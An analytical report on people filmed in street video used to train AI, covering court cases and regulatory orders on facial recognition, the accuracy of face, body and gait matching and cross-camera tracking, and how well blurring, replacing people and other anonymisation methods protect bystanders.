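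*Bridges* also deals with training data. Public authorities in Britain must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. Face matching can make more errors for groups that its training data represent poorly, but the supplier treated the details of the data as a trade secret. The court held that the police had breached this duty by never taking reasonable steps to check the software for bias. Training data were therefore relevant because of their effects on the people the police scanned, and nobody in the case spoke for the people whose faces had been used to train the software.

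In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the use of facial recognition on both past images and live video. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, a messaging service, and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. A week later they arrested him in the metro, apparently after live facial recognition located him there. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a demonstration.

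Glukhin could not prove that the police had used the software, because Russian law did not require them to keep a record of its use. The European court inferred that they had used it from how quickly they found him and from the government's failure to offer another explanation. The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. They considered such intrusive technology wholly disproportionate for identifying a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence.

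In both cases the interference came from comparing a face with other faces, and neither judgment depends on how the police obtained the original pictures. The South Wales cameras were openly marked, and the images of Glukhin were already public. Under *Glukhin*, even a search of existing pictures needs strong justification. The inference about missing records could also help future claimants, who rarely know what software the police have used on them.

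### Doorbells, glasses and shops

American suits increasingly involve people who did not buy the camera. Ring's Familiar Faces feature learns to recognise regular visitors, so it has to check the face of everyone who comes to the door. Amazon launched it in December 2025, but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which has its own restrictions on facial recognition. Companies that can switch off a feature by location have little reason to fight in court over BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law.

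People elsewhere have to rely on broader laws. Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, reports that Amazon argues the plaintiffs have not shown that it processed their faces, and cannot use general state laws to create biometric rights that legislators chose not to enact. Such processing is hard to prove because a passerby can show that a doorbell camera was there, but only Amazon's records would show whether its software measured her face.

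Google faces similar claims over its Nest cameras in three suits that a court has combined. Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, says the suits allege that the cameras' Familiar Faces feature stores faceprints of passers-by, neighbours and children. Virginia residents filed one of the suits in California, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. No court has yet decided whether a camera's owner can, in effect, consent for everyone who passes.

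The suits over Meta's glasses come closer to challenging training itself, but mostly on behalf of the people who wore them. Hong (2026) describes a September complaint alleging that Meta turned footage into training data without properly disclosing how it handled the recordings. An earlier suit followed reports in two Swedish newspapers that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had reviewed clips of people undressing and having sex. Its complaint quotes advertising slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The amended version also alleges that Meta's software for anonymising faces doesn't work (MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026)). These claims rest largely on what Meta promised its customers, so a stranger filmed by a wearer would need a different claim.

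Another suit, also from September 2026, concerns NameTag, a system that would let the glasses recognise faces. It includes people who have never used Meta's services. Kimery (2026), in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, says the plaintiffs accuse Meta of extracting biometric information for NameTag from Facebook and Instagram photographs. According to their lawyers' announcement, published by Orange Leader, they also claim that Meta's training of two image generators, Emu and Muse Image, itself created and stored biometric information about the people in the pictures.

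A shopper's suit against Home Depot raises the same issue on a smaller scale. In August 2025 Benjamin Jankowski alleged that a self-checkout screen in Chicago had drawn a green box around his face. A box shows that the software had found a face, but not whether it had measured the face well enough to recognise him again. Whether BIPA applies may depend on that measurement.

### Orders to destroy a model

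A company that pays money damages still keeps whatever it learned from the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, has sometimes gone further by requiring companies to destroy models. Its first such order over facial recognition was against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would not apply facial recognition unless they switched it on, although it was on by default for most users, except in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU, where they had a choice. The company also combined millions of faces from users' pictures with public datasets to develop its own recognition software, and kept photographs from closed accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photographs, the face embeddings of users who hadn't agreed to facial recognition, and any models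 or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

Two later orders concern practices closer to street video. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring of letting employees and contractors view private recordings and of using customers' videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The same year, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops, after its software had wrongly matched thousands of people to a list of suspected offenders. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

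The orders show that destroying a model is a workable remedy when a company knows which data it used. The companies agreed to the orders, so they are weaker evidence of when a court would impose that remedy. The FTC also has to identify an unfair or deceptive practice. Everalbum misled its users, and Ring used its customers' videos without their agreement. A robotaxi company that openly states in its privacy policy that it films the street for training has not deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to argue that the filming causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid.

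Rite Aid's shoppers could meet that standard because staff had followed them, searched them or accused them of theft. A pedestrian could also easily meet the requirement that the injury be unavoidable, since she can hardly stay off the street, but she would still need to identify an injury from AI training.

### Training on faces without making templates

Nearly all the successful American claims involve a company that made or used biometric templates. IBM had measured the faces in its dataset, Facebook compared faces to suggest names, and Clearview sold face searches. The main exception is Ring, where the FTC relied on customers' rights over private videos. A company that trains on thousands of hours of video showing recognisable faces, without making templates, may therefore have no obligations under BIPA to the people shown.

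BIPA's reach depends largely on what "scan of face geometry" means. The most helpful ruling for developers is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. To suggest names, Facebook turned every face into an embedding called a face signature and compared it with the stored templates of users who had allowed this. The Ninth Circuit held that BIPA covers only data that can identify someone. Meta had shown that nonusers' face signatures could not identify them, and it had not kept those signatures, so Zellmer lost.

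A developer of a pedestrian-counting model has an even better argument that its software does not scan face geometry. The software calculates with the pixels of faces, but so does a camera that focuses on them. If every such calculation were a scan of face geometry, BIPA would require written consent from everyone who walked past an ordinary digital camera, although the legislature expressly excluded photographs. Legislators were worried that people cannot replace stolen biometric data as they would a password, but an output such as "14 pedestrians" contains no biometric data to steal. Reading the Act this broadly could even discourage face blurring, because software must find a face before it can blur it.

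The plaintiffs in the Emu and Muse Image case can answer that the test in *Zellmer* is what the data can do, not what the company meant to do with them. If a model can produce a recognisable picture of a private person from her name, its parameters must contain enough about her face to identify her. The same is true of embeddings that can match pictures of the same woman, even if the developer wanted them only to find wet roads. If the rule depended on the company's stated purpose, the company could build a whole facial recognition system without consent by not calling it that until the day it was switched on.

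This second argument is strong for a generator that reproduces known individuals and for stored embeddings that can match people, but weak for a model that only learned from faces, because a general improvement in accuracy doesn't contain any one person's facial geometry. Courts have not settled which systems the argument covers. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over an online tool that maps a customer's face to show how glasses would look, but the deciding issue was an exemption for health care, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

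Since January 2026, Texas's biometric law has exempted the training, processing and storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing AI, unless someone uses or deploys a system to uniquely identify a specific individual. If a company later puts the identifiers to another commercial use, the ordinary duties and penalties apply. Texas is more generous to developers than Illinois because its exemption covers even templates. The table shows this difference for a company that films a street without consent from the people on it.

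| What the company does | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model to count pedestrians | Probably no claim | Probably no violation |
| Finds faces in order to blur them | Probably no claim if the software records only where the faces are | Probably no violation |
| Makes face templates to remove repeat appearances from a training set | Strong claim | Probably exempt while it uses them only for development |
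| Uses the templates to find a particular person | Strong claim | The exemption does not apply |
| Matches people by coat or gait | Probably no claim | Probably no violation |

The Texas approach has a sensible basis, since identification is the most direct harm to people, and developers may need face data to test for the kind of bias that worried the judges in *Bridges*. Its weakness is that the attorney general would have to find out what happened to a private training set after the company had finished with it. Illinois requires consent at the start, when a bystander can still refuse, but only if the company makes a template.

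## What surveillance abilities training on video produces

Texas's exemption for AI development assumes that training a model on people's faces does little harm until someone uses a system to identify a person. Whether that is true depends on what training on video makes possible. A model might reproduce footage of the woman at the junction. It might recognise or track people who were never in its training data. Or the danger might come mainly from a database of names, places and times, regardless of which model someone uses to search it.

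Each possibility calls for a different rule. If models reproduce footage, the people in the training data need protection. If models learn to follow strangers, everyone is equally exposed, and leaving a person out of the training data does not protect them. If the database is the problem, a ban on training would not solve it.

### Reproducing the footage

The best-known evidence on memorisation in image models concerns still pictures. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 pictures that appeared especially often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and generated 500 images from each caption. They recovered near-copies of about 100 training pictures, or roughly one in 3,500 of the pictures they tested, even though they had chosen the pictures most likely to be memorised.

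A passer-by in traffic video is probably at less risk of being reproduced by a model, because a given clip of her usually appears in the data once. Although a fixed camera records the same junction thousands of times, the people crossing it change. The lower risk is an inference from still images, and no published study appears to have measured how often a model trained on street video reproduces the people in it.

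Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade and found that 92 per cent dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. Less than 8 per cent dealt with other risks, such as models that infer private facts or compile scattered ones. The review concerns language models, but following people across cameras is also a risk that does not depend on memorisation.

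### How software decides that two pictures match

Software that matches faces, whole bodies or gait turns each recording into an embedding. It then calculates a similarity score for each pair of embeddings and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A face matcher uses a picture of the face, and a body matcher uses the whole figure, including clothes and build. A gait matcher needs a series of frames because one frame does not show how someone walks.

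Developers often train these models on three pictures at a time: one of a person, a second of the same person, and one of somebody else. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, gives the usual formula for the error:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, a is the first picture, p is another picture of the same person, n is a picture of somebody else, and α is a margin. Suppose the two pictures of the same person are 0.5 apart, the stranger's picture is 0.6 from the first, and the margin is 0.3. The error is then 0.2, and training adjusts the parameters to move the matching pictures closer together and the stranger's picture farther away. Once the stranger's picture is at least 0.3 farther from the first picture than the matching one is, the error is zero.

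After many thousands of such examples, the model has learned which differences to ignore, such as light and camera angle, and which to keep. It also works on people who were not in the training examples, because it does not depend on a list of known people.

Whoever runs the software chooses the threshold. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database, comparing pictures of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 stored images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But software with no threshold always returns somebody, even if the person in the picture is not in the database.

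At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who were absent from the database, but it found only 91.9 per cent of those who were present. At 0.8, it made false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. As the National Physical Laboratory points out, the direct risk from such an error falls on the person in the database whose photograph wrongly comes up, rather than on the unknown person in the picture.

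Officers normally review the candidates, but they cannot easily tell a good match from the closest of several poor ones. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a second model that estimates whether the person is in the database. The model worked with four face matchers, including on blurred and low-resolution pictures, and could reduce wrongful arrests if police adopted it.

### Ten thousand passers-by

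A very low error rate can still produce a great many errors, because each search compares one face with every face in the database. The expected number of false matches is:

searches × stored faces × false match rate

If a camera scans 10,000 passers-by against a million stored faces, none of them theirs, and the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, it would produce 10,000 × 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000 false matches, an average of one per passer-by. If the errors were independent, about 63 per cent of the passers-by would match at least one stranger. In practice errors cluster, as they did in the British test, so some groups would get far more than their share.

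A shorter watchlist would produce far fewer false matches. With 500 people on the list, about the number South Wales Police used, the same camera and software would produce five. If three people on the list also walked past and the software recognised all of them, five of the eight alerts would still be wrong. The operator could raise the threshold for a match, but would then miss more of the people it was looking for.

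Published results often use another measure, the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a wrong person. This rate already reflects the size of the database, so multiplying it by the number of stored faces would count them twice. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of people at a false positive identification rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, searches on 10,000 passers-by would return a wrong person about ten times. Achieving that rate with a database of a million faces would require an error rate of about one in a billion comparisons, a thousand times lower than in the first example.

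### What current tests measure

The NEC result comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from companies around the world. Good face matching is no longer limited to a few companies. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 on a NIST test of more than 350 algorithms that compare two photographs. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed only 1.08 per cent of pairs showing the same person, at a setting that wrongly matched one in a million pairs showing different people.

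The largest NIST tests now search a database of 12 million people. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, each search would return 12 strangers on average, so developers need a much lower error rate. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, says it came first in that test and cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 per cent in a year. Its announcement gives rankings but not error rates.

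People in the street mostly don't face the camera as they do in mugshots and visa photographs, so a NIST test of faces in video is more relevant to bystanders. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best algorithm from 2015 with the best from 2024 on the same footage. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that it made a fixed number of false matches, and then counted how many people it missed.

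| Footage | Faces in database | False matches allowed | Missed, 2015 | Missed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concourse, 48 hours | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space, 10 hours | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena, 133 hours | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Television news, 12 hours | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The footage did not change, so the whole improvement came from better software. A city that had kept its recordings from 2015 could now find many people in them whom the software of the time would have missed. The results may make the software look better than it is, because only 50 actors appeared in the concourse and 80 in the public space, many of the cameras were professional ones, and the databases were small by police standards. But the software clearly improved, so nobody can judge how much an archive will eventually reveal from what software can find in it today.

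Distance still protects people to some extent. Hom and colleagues report that software could recognise cooperative people through a long lens at 300 metres, even in turbulent air, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

Gait and body shape can help identify people when the face is too small or hidden. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system built for a US intelligence research programme. It was tested on 424 people, some filmed from drones or from as far as a kilometre away, against databases of about 880 people. When the face was unusable, the right person was among the top 20 candidates in 91 per cent of searches. With gait alone, the figure was 90.6 per cent.

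These figures overstate the system's ability because they assume that the person is in the database. When that was uncertain, and FarSight could return a false match in only 1 per cent of searches for people who were not in the database, it missed 69.3 per cent of those who were. A list of 20 candidates could help an investigator who has one suspect and time to check each match, but it would not be useful for an automatic alarm on a busy street. In a national database, the right person might not be among the top 20.

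### Following someone without a name

Software that is too weak to pick a stranger out of a national database can still follow her down a street. Suppose a camera records a woman leaving a junction, and the next camera is 200 metres away. She should reach it within a few minutes, during which perhaps 60 other people pass it. If the software wrongly matches one pair in every 1,000, the expected number of false matches is 60 × 1/1,000 = 0.06. Comparing her with 200,000 figures recorded across the city that day would produce an expected 200 false matches.

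Person re-identification software matches images of the same person across cameras. When it finds someone at a second camera, it uses that sighting to look for her at a third, and continues until it loses her. Each match has a time and place, so the matches together form the kind of trail that worries supporters of the mosaic theory. Building the trail doesn't require her name, though the trail may later reveal it by leading to her home.

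Errors build up as the software follows someone from camera to camera. If it is right 95 per cent of the time at each camera, it has about a 36 per cent chance of following them past 20 cameras without a mistake. A person checking the clips can correct many of these errors. With that help, the software is more dangerous than its unaided accuracy suggests.

Clothes account for much of a model's ability to find other pictures of the same person. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) measured this on low-resolution pictures of pedestrians, using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when the right pictures come near the top of the results. The model scored 33.8 with the whole figure, 25.6 with only the clothes on the upper body, and 18.5 with only a bag.

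Such a trail tends to break when the woman changes her coat. But if it ended at her home in the evening, someone can start tracking her again from there the next morning. Gait can also link footage of her from different days, even in different clothes, because FarSight was trained on recordings of people who changed clothes between sessions.

### What general models can infer

A vision-language model trained on captioned web photographs can often name a celebrity because the name appeared beside many pictures of that person. Street footage rarely comes with the names of the people in it, so training on it is unlikely to teach a model to name strangers. It could still make the model better at describing them, so that an operator who has no picture of someone could search for "a man with a crutch and a green rucksack".

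General models can also infer things that nobody wrote down. One risk Mireshghallah and Li identify is that such a model can work out a precise location from a seemingly anonymous photograph. They distinguish this from aggregation, in which a model with a search tool collects scattered facts that were already public. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, which is useful to a thief because people use pet names to recover passwords. Changing the training data would not prevent aggregation, because the information comes from the web.

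It is harder to say how well models infer religion, health or income from video. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what they thought vision-language models could infer from videos they posted. Fourteen mentioned places or activities. One said a model had identified their street from a photo of a pigeon, and another said a model had named the right province but then the wrong city. The interviews cover only what users noticed and remembered, so they can't show how often models are right. Some photo files also contain the coordinates where the picture was taken, so a model that seems to recognise a street may only have read those.

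A test on street video would need footage of people who had agreed to reveal the traits being inferred, so that researchers could check the model's answers. Without such a test, claims that models can infer a stranger's beliefs from her appearance deserve caution. Wrong guesses can also do harm, because an employer or police officer may act on them as readily as on correct ones.

### How much comes from footage of public places

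Developers of facial recognition rely little on street video. They need many pictures of the same face, labelled as the same person, and the web has enormous numbers of these. Liu and colleagues trained FarSight's face model on a collection of web faces and on recordings of 3,194 people made for the research programme. If a government banned all training on street video, face matching would probably remain about as accurate.

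Following people by their whole appearance is a harder case. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of it. They made two training sets from YouTube clips, each with about 93,000 images of about 3,300 objects. One set included 1,792 people, and the other had none. They trained models on each set to match pictures of the same object, then tested the models on people.

Removing every person from the training data made surprisingly little difference. One model, based on the widely used image model CLIP, scored 88.7 on people in YouTube clips when its training set included people and 86.8 when it did not. On Market-1501, a standard test made from the footage of six cameras on a Chinese university campus, it scored 26.3 with people in the training set and 23.5 without them.

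CLIP had already learned from about 400 million captioned web pictures, many of which show people, so the researchers also trained the same kind of model from scratch. Without people in the training set, it scored 78.4 on the YouTube clips and 17.7 on Market-1501, again only slightly below the version trained with people included. A model that learns to tell one car or dog from another apparently learns much of what it needs to tell people apart. A rule requiring developers to cut every bystander out of their footage would not remove this ability.

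It was a modest ability, however. The YouTube scores are probably high because the pictures of each person come from one clip, with the same clothes and light. The campus test is closer to real surveillance, and there a model that had learned from labelled camera footage did much better:

| What the model learned from | Score on Market-1501 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned web pictures (CLIP) | 14.7 | Nguyen and colleagues |
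| The same, plus YouTube objects without people | 23.5 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| The same, plus YouTube objects and people | 26.3 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Captioned web pictures, plus labelled footage from 15 cameras | 50.6 | Balasubramanian |

The last row comes from a separate study, so its scores may not be comparable with the others. Balasubramanian also tested an unmodified CLIP model on Market-1501 and got a score of 0.43, while Nguyen and colleagues got 14.7 with the same design. The second team cut away the background behind each person, which may explain part of the gap, but a thirtyfold difference suggests that the two studies measure performance differently. The camera-trained model's lead was also much smaller on one collection of more varied scenes, where it scored 16.3 and the best general model scored 14.0. Training on camera footage probably does help with following people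 on similar cameras, but these figures don't show by how much.

The camera-trained model was trained on footage in which someone had marked which pictures from different cameras showed the same person. A developer with raw traffic video has no such labels but doesn't need people to make them by hand, because software can produce rough ones by tracking each figure from frame to frame.

Researchers have used web video to train models for person re-identification. *Unsupervised Pre-training for Person Re-identification* (2020) introduced LUPerson, a collection of unlabelled pictures of people. According to *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Pre-Training with Intra-Identity Regularization for Person Re-Identification* (2021), it holds 4,180,243 pictures of more than 200,000 people, taken from 46,260 YouTube videos. *Large-Scale Pre-training for Person Re-identification with Noisy Labels*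 (2022) then added labels automatically, using tracking. Models first trained on this data beat those first trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, "by a large margin".

The YouTube result is the best evidence that training on large amounts of ordinary video improves a model's ability to follow people. It also shows that a developer can get such video without putting up a camera. Street footage might work even better, since it shows people from the angles that surveillance cameras use, but the YouTube result doesn't establish that.

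Developers can also train surveillance models on staged and synthetic data. FarSight's gait model learned from the programme's recordings and from public gait datasets. On footage where faces were visible, the gait model's top-20 score rose from 49.5 to 93.2 per cent between two versions of the system. Liu and colleagues credit the increase mainly to building on a large general-purpose vision model. For body matching, researchers have made PersonX, a set of 1,266 computer-generated people, each seen by six virtual cameras. PersonX contains no bystanders, but it may not fully replace real footage.

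Once researchers release real footage, it is hard to take back. The DukeMTMC dataset came from eight cameras on the campus of Duke University in North Carolina, and the university withdrew it in 2019 after criticism of how researchers had collected and shared it. More than six years later, Balasubramanian was still using a version with 36,411 images of 1,404 people to test models. Surveillance software can be tested on the withdrawn images without being trained on them, so the people in them are still used to measure how well it works.

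In a much broader study in *Nature* in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced where computer vision research ends up by analysing more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people. The researchers also found that papers often referred to people as "objects". Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University as the two institutions that produced the most such research.

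The study is strong evidence that surveillance is a normal use of this research rather than a rare misuse. It is weaker evidence about training footage. The conference published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s, so the fivefold rise in the count could partly reflect the growth of the field. Extracting data about people also includes detecting a pedestrian so that a car can brake. A patent that cites a paper may use its method but none of its data, or may never become a product.

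No published study appears to isolate how much surveillance ability comes from video of public places. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without street footage, replacing the missing hours with web video or synthetic scenes, and then test them on people and cameras that appear in none of the training data. Varying the amount of footage would also help, because a developer who needs 100 hours poses a different problem from one who needs 100,000. Companies with large street archives could run this experiment most easily, but they have little reason to publish a result showing that models trained on their traffic footage also learn to follow people.

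## Blurring, filtering and deleting footage, and how well they work

Milestone replaces the faces in its street video, while Uber leaves them visible. There are other ways to protect a bystander. She might refuse to be recorded before the camera stores anything, or software in the camera might cover her. The developer might blur or remove her later, delete the clip, or try to make a finished model forget the clip. These measures fail at very different rates, and most leave something that could still identify her.

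### Refusing by signal

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, built a phone app that lets a bystander tell a nearby camera to blur her face. She can swipe a hand past her face, wear an LED that flashes a code, or carry a radio tag that the phone can locate. The app checks that the signal came from where she is standing, so that a stranger can't signal for her, and blurs her face before the phone stores or sends the video. The researchers tried each signal 20 times at each distance, with one person standing still in normal indoor light:

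| Signal | Longest range | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gesture | 3 metres | 90–100% | Up to 0.2 seconds |
| Flashing LED | 10 metres | 85–100% | About 0.6 seconds |
| Radio tag | 10 metres | 85–100% | About 2 seconds |

The system is harder to use on streets. In bright sunlight, the LED worked only 65 per cent of the time at ten metres. A robotaxi at 30 miles an hour covers that distance in about three-quarters of a second, so it would have passed before the tag took effect. The phone could handle about eight faces at once, fewer than there are at many crossings. Because there is no common standard, the signal works only with cameras that run this app, and those cameras show a person's face until that person objects.

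Even when the app works, it hides only her face. The radio tag also broadcasts over Bluetooth, and if its address never changed, someone could use it to follow her.

### Covering people inside the device

Smart glasses could instead hide everyone's body by default. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds people in each frame and covers each person's whole body with a grey rectangle before the video leaves the glasses. A cloud service can later generate a synthetic person who makes similar movements in the same place.

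The rectangles covered 98.5 per cent of the pixels that showed people, but only 87.8 per cent when the wearer's head moved quickly. In a stricter test that counted everyone, including small figures in the background, the detector found about 87 per cent of people. The prototype needed 21 seconds to process 10 seconds of video, but it ran on a small computer without an AI chip, so real glasses might be faster.

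A standard gait-recognition model did no better than chance with the rectangles. Movement was harder to hide. The cloud service receives a skeleton of the real person, with altered proportions and smoothed motion, to animate the synthetic one. Umair and colleagues trained a matcher on these altered skeletons, and it picked the right person out of 50 in 26.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 90.3 per cent for the original skeletons and 1.9 per cent by chance. A simpler matcher not trained on altered skeletons managed only 3.8 per cent, so testing a safeguard against an unprepared attacker can make it look much better than it is.

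The glasses discard the original frames but keep an encrypted picture of each person, so that a trusted third party can restore anyone who later agrees to appear. The system also makes an encrypted face embedding of each bystander and compares it with registered ones to find out whom to ask. This feature is meant to respect consent, but it creates what looks very much like a biometric template before anyone has consented. A company could avoid this by leaving out the restoration feature.

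### Finding and blurring faces

Most developers blur faces after recording. A detector draws a box around each face, and software blurs what is inside. This works only if the detector finds the face and nobody can undo the blur.

The largest check of the first step used still images. DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and its download software blurs faces unless the user switches this off. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, ran a second face detector on 100,000 of the images. They then looked through those in which only the second detector had found a face, and 854 showed real people. At that rate, the full collection has at least 100 million images with unblurred faces. The true number is probably higher, since the second detector misses faces too. Most of the unblurred faces they found were smaller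 than 20 by 20 pixels, which makes them hard to recognise, but many were clear.

Face blurring does not remove other personal data. In a sample of 0.1 per cent of the collection, Hong and colleagues found credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates, and they estimate that the whole collection contains at least 136,000 CVs of people they could have traced online. Some image files included a full name and precise coordinates. The collection also includes the position of every face the first detector found, which would help anyone trying to extract the faces.

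In video, the detector has to succeed again in every frame. Suppose it finds a face in 99 per cent of frames, and a woman takes 12 seconds to cross a junction, which is 300 frames at 25 frames a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing her at least once would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average three frames would show her face, and one clear frame may be enough for a face matcher.

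Real errors cluster, because a detector that misses her while her head is turned will probably miss her in the next frame too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it either finds or misses her for 30 frames at a time. Over ten such blocks, the chance of at least one miss falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, but each miss exposes her for more than a second. The average is still three missed frames per person, but they fall on fewer people. Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people, since the faces missed in CommonPool were on average darker as well as smaller. A developer who reports only the share of faces found per frame therefore leaves out how likely a bystander is to be exposed, for how long, and whether some kinds of people are missed more often.

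Blurring can sometimes be partly reversed. In *Privacy Blur*, a 2025 paper from Meta's research laboratory, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tried to undo the blurring from two common software libraries by searching for a picture that would give the same result when blurred. On blurred licence plates, a plate reader got 35 per cent of characters right before the reversal and 88 per cent after it. With a stronger blur, the figures were 26 and 60 per cent. The attacker in this test knew the exact software and settings, which some dataset publishers release. For ethical reasons, the researchers measured the results on plates and digits instead of faces.

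Replacing a region with a few large blocks of average colour destroys detail that no calculation can recover. On plates treated this way, the reversal gained nothing. Developers lose little accuracy by choosing this safer method. An image classifier that Mahloujifar and colleagues trained on ordinary pictures was right 75.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent with blurred faces, 75.4 with each face reduced to a single colour and 75.1 with faces blacked out. Models that estimate body pose lost more, between 1.1 and 2.5 points. None of these tests measured whether a car could still detect where a pedestrian was looking, so they don't answer Uber's argument, but they do weaken the case for visible faces in most other traffic models.

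The loss may be greater in some street systems. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, a 2026 paper reviewing earlier experiments, reports that anonymisation affects smaller models and higher-resolution inputs more. A camera on a lamp-post may well run a small model on high-resolution images.

### Replacing faces and whole bodies

Synthetic replacement is meant to keep information that blurring destroys. Software removes the face, or the whole person, and generates someone else in the same position. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) compared several treatments on 50 clips of people. It used pictures from the first part of an original clip to search for the same person in the last part of all the treated clips. Guessing would succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

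| Treatment | Matched by whole appearance | Matched by face | Matched by gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Face replaced | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Whole person replaced | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |
| Whole person covered in grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% |

Replacing only the face gave no protection against a matcher that uses the whole body. The small rise in recognition, from 95.0 to 97.5 per cent, is probably noise. The clips overstate the matchers' accuracy, because each person appears in the same clothes and the same place throughout. In a second test, on video from a head-worn camera in a museum, the same matcher recognised only 29.4 per cent of people in untreated footage. Replacing their faces did not change that figure, while replacing their whole bodies reduced it to 12.2 per cent.

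Gait remains recognisable because the software is supposed to preserve what people are doing. *StablePrivacy* (2026), which also replaces whole people, reports the same problem on a standard test set, where gait recognition fell from between 22 and 25 per cent to about 13 per cent. Developers can make gait harder to recognise by copying movement less faithfully. Chen and colleagues' method reveals less about gait than a rival that copies poses closely, but its synthetic people match the original poses much less accurately. For a model that has to predict whether someone will step into the road, inaccurate poses could matter more than a small loss in classification accuracy.

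A developer can't easily look up which method is best, because most published results can't be compared. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on removing identity from faces and found over 60 datasets and 20 measures of success. The paper's own scoring system combines privacy with usefulness and rewards methods that preserve a person's apparent age, gender and ethnicity. A researcher studying expressions may need those details, but a bystander might want them hidden too.

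### Removing people

If the people in a video are irrelevant, the developer can cover all of them. Yang and Hostens (2026) did this in *OpenVeil* for the staff and visitors who appeared in 651 hours of video of calves on two Dutch dairy farms. One model draws a box around anything that might be a person, including many calves. A second model, trained on footage from the same barns, rejects the false alarms. A human reviewer then checks the frames where mistakes are most likely, and the software covers each remaining box with coarse blocks of colour.

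In a test on 731 frames, the two models covered all 172 people and put a box where there was nobody in 3.3 per cent of frames. The best single detector covered 126 people at the same rate of false boxes. A face detector found a face for only 66 people, because many were bending over, facing away, or visible only as a pair of boots behind a pen.

The perfect score needs some caution because the reviewer marked the people while checking the software's suggestions, so the count leaves out anyone both missed. Even if the count is complete, Yang and Hostens calculate that the system could miss up to 1.7 per cent of people, or 5.6 per cent if results for people in the same frame are not independent. On a harder set of frames, the system covered 140 of 145 people.

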